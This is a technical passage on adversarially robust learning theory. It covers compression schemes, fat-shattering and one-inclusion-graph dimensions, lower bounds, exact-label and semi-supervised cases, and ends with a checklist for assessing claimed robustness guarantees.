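Each training example's cutoff is again the robust error on that example of h\*, the function that robust ERM returns on the whole sample. The learner rounds the cutoff up to a multiple of a small constant times ε/p, so that h\* still meets it, and treats it as part of the example. The counting argument still holds because it compares each function with the label of one example at a time and doesn't require η to be the same for all examples.

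For any weights on the m training examples, we draw about 3q_max examples at random according to those weights, where q_max is the bound on the number of leave-one-out errors. The bagged median of this draw misses examples with at most 1/3 of the total weight in expectation, so some draw gives a weak predictor that achieves this bound. The predictor hits an example x if it stays within the cutoff, plus a small slack, on all of U(x).

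Boosting can therefore run on the m original examples, as in the agnostic reduction for a fixed cutoff. It can use the same coefficient in every round, so the final median weights all weak predictors equally and the compression scheme doesn't need to store coefficients. After T rounds, the share of training examples on which at least half of the weak predictors miss is at most 0.943ᵀ. With 1,000 examples, this bound falls below 1/1,000 after 118 rounds, so the share must be zero and the median meets every cutoff up to the slack.

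The compression size is the number of rounds times 3q_max, plus the bits for the rounded cutoffs. The agnostic compression bound gives

$$m=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{fat}(H,c\varepsilon/p)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

For functions of bounded variation, removing the dual dimension hardly changes the rate of ε⁻³, because their dual dimension is only logarithmic. For linear predictors with unlimited coordinates and an arbitrary perturbation map, the rate improves from ε⁻⁶ to ε⁻⁴, so halving ε multiplies the number of examples needed by 16 instead of 64.

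Most of the ingredients are already published. Rudelson and Vershynin proved the covering bound, and both binary papers use the step from leave-one-out errors to a high-probability bound. Montasser boosts bagged predictors on the original sample in his agnostic result, though only for classification. Median boosting and the compression bound are standard. Nobody has published the counting argument for medians, its version with a separate cutoff for each example, or the sample sizes that follow from them. A complete proof would also have to state measurability assumptions, as Hanneke and Shaeiri do for their vote shares, and handle classes in which no function attains the infimum of the robust loss.

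### Compression for squared loss without an adversary

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues also avoided the dual dimension in a compression scheme for a related problem, ordinary regression with squared loss. On every training sample, the rebuilt predictor's average loss is within α of the best in H. The size of the scheme is of order fat(H, cα)·log³(2/α). Older results already implied a bound without the dual dimension, but it grew like fat(H, cα)/α². For α = 0.01, ignoring constants, the factor multiplying the dimension falls from 10,000 to about 150.

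The size must still depend on α. Zhang and colleagues show that it must be at least of order log(1/α) even for the class of all functions on a single input, which has dimension 1, because the scheme has to record the approximate average label.

Their scheme also boosts weak predictors and takes an unweighted median, but it stops early, allowing the median to be badly wrong on a share α²/64 of the training examples. Squared loss is at most 1, so these examples add at most α²/64 to the average loss. For α = 0.1, the allowed share is 1 in 6,400, and 272 rounds are enough for any number of training examples. With so few predictors, the scheme can skip thinning, the step that introduced the dual dimension.

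This allowance is too large for an inflated sample. Suppose each of 1,000 training examples has 10,000 perturbations, for ten million points in total. A share of 1 in 6,400 is about 1,560 points, enough for every example to have a perturbation where the median is inaccurate. The median could then be accurate at almost every point and still have a robust loss close to 1 on every example. To prevent this, the allowed share must shrink as 1/K, where K is the number of representatives per example, and the number of rounds grows with log K. By the covering bound for the dual class, log K can be of order fat\*(H, cα), up to logarithms, so the number of rounds can still depend on the dual dimension.

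The allowance works again with bagged weak predictors, because boosting then counts training examples instead of perturbations. If the final median fails on a share ε of the examples, the average robust loss rises by at most ε, regardless of how many perturbations each example has. Boosting in the sketch for average loss can therefore stop after about 17·ln(1/ε) rounds, which is 79 for ε = 0.01, regardless of the number of training examples.

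## When a finite fat-shattering dimension is not needed

If fat(H, γ) is infinite at the relevant scale, none of the bounds so far gives a finite sample size, but the class may still be robustly learnable. That depends on whether the guarantee must hold for one perturbation map or for all of them, and on whether the labels are exact.

### One known perturbation map

Let H contain every function from an infinite set X to [0,1], and let the adversary replace any input with any other, so that U(x) = X. H shatters every finite set of inputs at every scale up to 1/2, so its fat-shattering dimension is infinite.

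A few thousand examples are nevertheless enough. Let a and b be the lowest and highest values of a function h (or the infimum and supremum), c = (a + b)/2 their midpoint and r = (b − a)/2 half their distance. The adversary can always reach the value farther from the label, so

$$\sup_{z\in X}|h(z)-y|\;=\;\max\{|a-y|,\,|b-y|\}\;=\;|c-y|+r .$$

The constant function c is therefore better than h by r on every example, and the learner only has to compete with constants. Forty constants cover [0,1] to within 0.0125. The earlier bound for finite covers then shows that about 7,200 examples suffice for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The learned constant may predict poorly. For example, if half the labels are 0 and half are 1, no function has an average robust error below 1/2.

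Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) give the binary version of this example in *Adversarially Robust Learning*. If some classifier has zero robust error when U(x) = X, it must be constant. Every label is then the same, so one example is enough to determine it, even though the class has infinite VC dimension.

A finite fat-shattering dimension can be unnecessary even if the adversary can change only part of the input. Suppose a patient's record contains a weight, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a free-text field, and the adversary can rewrite only the text. Let H contain every dosing rule that is 1-Lipschitz in the weight for each fixed text. H has infinite fat-shattering dimension because, at any one weight, the dose can depend on the text in any way.

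For each weight w, let a(w) and b(w) be the lowest and highest doses that a rule gives as the text varies. Both are 1-Lipschitz in w, and so is their midpoint c(w). By the same formula as before, the rule that ignores the text and prescribes c(w) does at least as well on every patient. The learner therefore needs to consider only Lipschitz functions of the weight, for which the earlier figure of 77,000 examples applies at ε = 0.1. Montasser and colleagues give a binary counterpart, with linear classifiers on infinitely many features, all but d of which the adversary can change. Projecting the data onto the d protected features makes the class learnable from a number of examples proportional to d.

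### Every perturbation map at once

A guarantee that holds for every U must also hold for U(x) = {x}, where the adversary does nothing and robust regression is ordinary regression. Ordinary regression in the agnostic setting requires a finite fat-shattering dimension, so the guarantee does too. Aiyer and colleagues credit the proof to Bartlett and Long, and a short version of the argument also gives the right scale.

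Suppose H γ-shatters d inputs xᵢ with reference values rᵢ. Draw inputs uniformly from these d points, and fix the label of each point as 0 or 1 by a separate fair coin flip. Shattering provides a function in H that is at least rᵢ + γ wherever the label is 1 and at most rᵢ − γ wherever it is 0. Its absolute error at xᵢ is at most 1 − rᵢ − γ if the label is 1 and at most rᵢ − γ if it is 0, which averages to at most 1/2 − γ over the coin flip. At an input missing from the training sample, the label is independent of everything in the sample. Any prediction v there has an error of 1 − v or v with equal probability, so its average error is 1/2.

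The learner can be exactly right on the inputs it has seen, but these make up at most a share m/d of the total. Its expected excess error over the best function in H, averaged over the coin flips, is therefore at least

$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac md\Big)-\Big(\frac12-\gamma\Big)\;=\;\gamma-\frac{m}{2d}.$$

If fat(H, γ) is infinite, d can be as large as we like for any fixed m, so no number of examples brings the guaranteed excess error below γ. Aiyer and colleagues proved an equivalence that makes this threshold exact when there is no adversary.

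When the dimension is finite, this bound on the number of examples is weak. For the linear class with 400 or more coordinates, d = 400 at γ = 0.05, and the inequality only shows that reaching an accuracy of 0.025 takes at least 20 examples. Two-valued classes give a more informative limit, because their ordinary agnostic rate implies that no general bound for robust regression can grow more slowly than fat/ε². The published median bound of Attias and Hanneke exceeds this by factors involving the dual dimension and logarithms, and the unreviewed bagging sketch exceeds it by logarithmic factors only.

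The lower bound depends on the dimension at scale γ itself, but the robust upper bounds depend on it at a small constant fraction of the target accuracy. The analysis of (η, β)-regression by Attias and Hanneke uses the dimension at scale β/40, so it cannot guarantee a slack β below 0.4 for a class whose dimension is finite only above scale 0.01.

The learner that Aiyer and colleagues analyse at the exact scale does not carry over directly to the adversarial setting. It builds a finite cover of H on the training inputs and the test input together, chooses the function in the cover that best fits half of the sample, and returns that function's value at the test input. The proof assumes that the test input is drawn in the same way as the training inputs. Under attack, the learner receives a perturbation z of the test input, chosen by the adversary, and the cover and prediction can change with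 z.

**The gap for a particular class.** A bound in terms of fat(H, cε) can also grow too fast as ε shrinks. For the 1-Lipschitz functions on [0,1], fat(H, cε)/ε² grows like ε⁻³, and so does the bound for robust ERM from a single cover. Chaining, a standard technique that combines covers with accuracies t = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, does better. The logarithm of the number of functions in the cover at accuracy t is of order 1/t, and refining the cover at that level changes each robust loss by at most a multiple of t. Each level therefore adds at most about

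$$t\sqrt{\frac{1/t}{m}}\;=\;\sqrt{\frac tm}$$

to the gap between training and expected robust loss. These terms form a geometric series with a sum of order 1/√m. Robust ERM thus needs only on the order of 1/ε² examples for this class, for every U. No learner can improve on that rate, because even the constant functions need this many examples when the labels come from a slightly biased coin.

### Exact labels

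The lower bound above uses labels of 0 and 1, which show only whether the best function is high or low at an input. A label that equals the function's exact value can show much more. With such labels, a class can be learnable even if its fat-shattering dimension is infinite, whether or not there is an adversary.

For every infinite sequence b of zeros and ones, define a function on the positive integers by

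$$h_b(i)=0.8\,b_i+0.b_1b_2b_3\ldots,$$

where the last term is a decimal number with the digits of b. If b starts 0110 and continues with zeros, the function takes the values 0.011, 0.811, 0.811 and 0.011 at the first four inputs. Values are either at most 0.112 or at least 0.8, in any pattern, so the class shatters every finite set of inputs at γ = 0.3. But a single exact label identifies the function. A learner that sees 0.811 at input 2 subtracts 0.8 and reads off all the digits.

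This works only if the labels are exact. If they may differ from h_b by up to η = 0.0012, they can be rounded to show b₁, b₂ and the digit bᵢ of their own input, but no other digits. On inputs after the second, the learner must then again learn an arbitrary sequence. The label at an unseen input can take either of two values that are 0.8 apart, so for small β any prediction misses with probability at least 1/2. A smaller positive η reveals only a few more digits. This class is therefore learnable from one example at η = 0, but realizable (η, β)-regression is impossible for every η > 0 if η + β is at most 0.4.

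*Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression* characterises learning from exact labels with a scaled version of the one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced for classification. Suppose a function's value is hidden at one of n inputs. The learner cannot distinguish between functions in H that agree on the other n − 1 values, so it must make one prediction for the whole group. A rule picks a prediction for every group, and each prediction must be the value of one of the group's members at the hidden input. A function's error count under a rule is the number of inputs at which the rule's prediction is off by more than γ when that input's value is hidden. The dimension at scale γ is the largest n for which there are n inputs and a finite set of functions such that, under every rule, at least one of the functions has an error count above n/3. A class is learnable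 from exact labels if and only if this dimension is finite at every scale.

For the decimal class, the dimension is 1 at small scales. With n = 1 there are no visible values, so all functions are in one group and no single prediction suits them all. With n ≥ 2, any visible value identifies the function, so each group contains one function and the rule always predicts correctly.

### A dimension for each class and perturbation map

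In 2022, Montasser and colleagues found a dimension for binary robust learning that is finite exactly when H is learnable for a given U. They needed a new kind of learner, because their 2019 learner can fail on easily learned classes with infinite VC dimension.

One such class is defined on three inputs uₙ, vₙ and zₙ for each positive integer n. Every function in the class equals 1 at uₙ and 0 at vₙ, but can take either value at zₙ. Under U, the adversary can move only one of uₙ and vₙ to zₙ, and which one varies with n. A learner that knows U needs no training data, because it can predict 1 at zₙ if zₙ belongs to U(uₙ) and 0 if zₙ belongs to U(vₙ).

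Montasser and colleagues call a learner local if it knows U only at the training inputs. Let the distribution be uniform over the inputs uₙ and vₙ for 3m values of n. After m examples, a local learner has seen neither input for at least 2m of these values. It can only guess at each corresponding zₙ, and a wrong guess causes an error on one of the two inputs. Its expected robust error is therefore at least

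$$\frac23\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac12=\frac16 .$$

Adversarial training is local. The boosting and bagging learners described earlier are also local, because they use U only to run robust ERM on training examples. When the fat-shattering dimension is infinite, their guarantees no longer hold, and for some problems they fail where another learner would succeed.

The ordinary one-inclusion graph does not help either, because it depends on the test input. Two perturbations of the same x can produce different graphs and so different predictions. Montasser and colleagues instead define one global graph for each sample size n. Its vertices are all datasets of n examples that some function in H fits without robust error. An edge joins two datasets if they share n − 1 examples and the remaining examples have different labels but a common perturbation z. A learner that has seen the shared examples and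 receives z cannot tell which dataset z came from. It must choose one of the labels, which amounts to directing the edge towards one of the datasets.

An example in a dataset counts as a failure if one of its edges points away from that dataset. If no dataset has more than q failures, the corresponding learner, trained on n − 1 examples, has an expected robust error of at most q/n. The best way to direct the edges gives a nearly optimal learner, whose worst-case expected error with 2n − 1 training examples is at most four times that of any learner with n. This shows that such a learner exists but doesn't give a practical method, because the graph contains every robustly realizable dataset of the given size.

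The dimension D is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph forces at least n/3 failures on some dataset, however the edges are directed. When U(x) = X, the graph has no edges for n ≥ 2, since one shared example already determines the label of every other, so D is at most 1. In general, the number of examples m needed in the realizable setting satisfies

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{D}{\varepsilon}\right)\;\le\;m\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{D}{\varepsilon}\log^2\frac{D}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

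and in the agnostic setting about D/ε² examples are enough, up to logarithms.

Montasser and colleagues conjectured that D is at most a constant times the VC dimension d for every U. Montasser proved this in August 2026 as a consequence of his bagging analysis. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* bounds the number of leave-one-out errors by 60d, which gives an explicit constant. Directing every edge by the bagged vote produces at most 60d failures per dataset, which is less than n/3 when n > 180d, so D ≤ 180d.

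Another of their conjectures is that a simpler dimension, defined without directing edges, determines the sample complexity for each H and U. This dimension is the largest n for which there is a finite collection of datasets of size n such that every example in every dataset has an edge to another dataset in the collection. It equals the VC dimension when the adversary does nothing. The September 2026 paper still lists the conjecture as an open problem.

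A still simpler candidate is the robust shattering dimension from 2019. It is the largest k for which there are k pairs of inputs (xᵢ⁺, xᵢ⁻), each pair sharing a perturbation zᵢ, such that H can robustly fit every choice of one input from each pair, with xᵢ⁺ labelled +1 and xᵢ⁻ labelled −1. This dimension gives a lower bound on the sample size, but Montasser and colleagues conjecture that it can stay bounded while D grows without limit.

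### A real-valued version of the graph argument

The same reasoning works for realizable (η, β)-regression with a fixed U. The derivation here is unreviewed and leaves out measurability.

A prediction rule takes n − 1 examples and an input z and returns a number. Given a dataset of n examples that some function in H fits robustly within η, we use the rule to predict each example from the other n − 1, and count the examples for which it misses by η + β at some perturbation. Let qₙ be the smallest number such that some rule's count never exceeds qₙ on any such dataset. With n − 1 training examples, that rule's expected share of misses is at most qₙ/n.

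Conversely, suppose some learner with n training examples has an expected share of misses of at most e on every realizable distribution. We turn it into a rule for datasets of size 2n as follows. Given 2n − 1 examples and an input z, the rule draws n of the examples at random with replacement, runs the learner on them, and returns the median of its prediction at z over all possible draws. If this median misses on the left-out example, the learner misses it on at least half of the draws. A random sample of n from all 2n examples omits any given one with probability at least 1/2. Adding up these probabilities over the 2n examples gives a count of at most 8ne, and therefore

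$$\frac{q_{2n}}{2n}\;\le\;4e .$$

So H is robustly learnable at this tolerance if and only if qₙ/n goes to zero. As in the binary case, this happens exactly when the largest n with qₙ ≥ n/3 is finite. Some learner then misses on less than a third of any realizable distribution, and median boosting reduces this share as far as needed. When H contains all functions and U(x) = X, a rule that returns the midpoint between the lowest and highest visible labels has a count of at most 2. This is because all labels in a realizable dataset are within η of a single number, and only the unique lowest and highest labels can lie outside the range of the others.

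### Replacing labels with unlabelled data

Robust learning may need many examples but few labels. In the class with inputs uₙ, vₙ and zₙ, suppose the adversary can now move both uₙ and vₙ to zₙ. Every function gives 1 at uₙ and 0 at vₙ, so none is robustly correct on both, and a realizable distribution contains at most one of them for each n. To predict at zₙ, the learner has to find out which one occurs, and one unlabelled example of it is enough. With 1,000 values of n, about 7,400 unlabelled examples bring the expected robust error down to 5%.

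Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, prove that such reductions in labels are possible in general for two-valued functions. If the learner has about as many unlabelled examples as a supervised method would need labelled ones, the number of labels it needs depends on a different dimension, the largest number of inputs for which every labelling has a function in H that takes the assigned label on all of each set U(xᵢ). This dimension is 0 in the example, since every function gives 1 at uₙ and 0 at vₙ. In general, it can be arbitrarily smaller than the number of labelled examples that supervised robust learning needs. Ordinary learning has no such gap in the worst case.

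Their learner first uses the labelled examples to train a predictor that only has to be accurate on unperturbed inputs. This predictor labels the unlabelled examples, and a supervised robust learner then trains on the resulting data. Functions with values 0 and 1 are real-valued, so the example shows that robust regression can also need far fewer labels than inputs. But the theorem of Attias and colleagues does not give the number of labels that a general real-valued class needs.

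### Checking a claimed guarantee

Five questions help in judging a claim that a learner is provably robust:

- Does it bound the average loss or the share of large errors? Both kinds of guarantee assume here that the original label is still correct after the perturbation.
- At what scale does the dimension appear, and is the margin γ or γ/2? For linear functions with unlimited coordinates, a scale 40 times smaller makes the dimension 1,600 times larger.
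- Does it hold for every U? If not, it may depend on the number of perturbations or the norm of the attack, or require a learner that knows U beyond the training inputs.
- Is the final predictor in H? A guarantee for a vote or median does not apply to its individual members, each of which may fail on its own.
- How many times must the learner run robust ERM, and can it solve each problem exactly? Adversarial training may overlook the worst perturbation of a training input, in which case its training loss is too optimistic. In the agnostic setting, Montasser's claim of computational efficiency also requires an efficient way to evaluate the robust loss of a given function.
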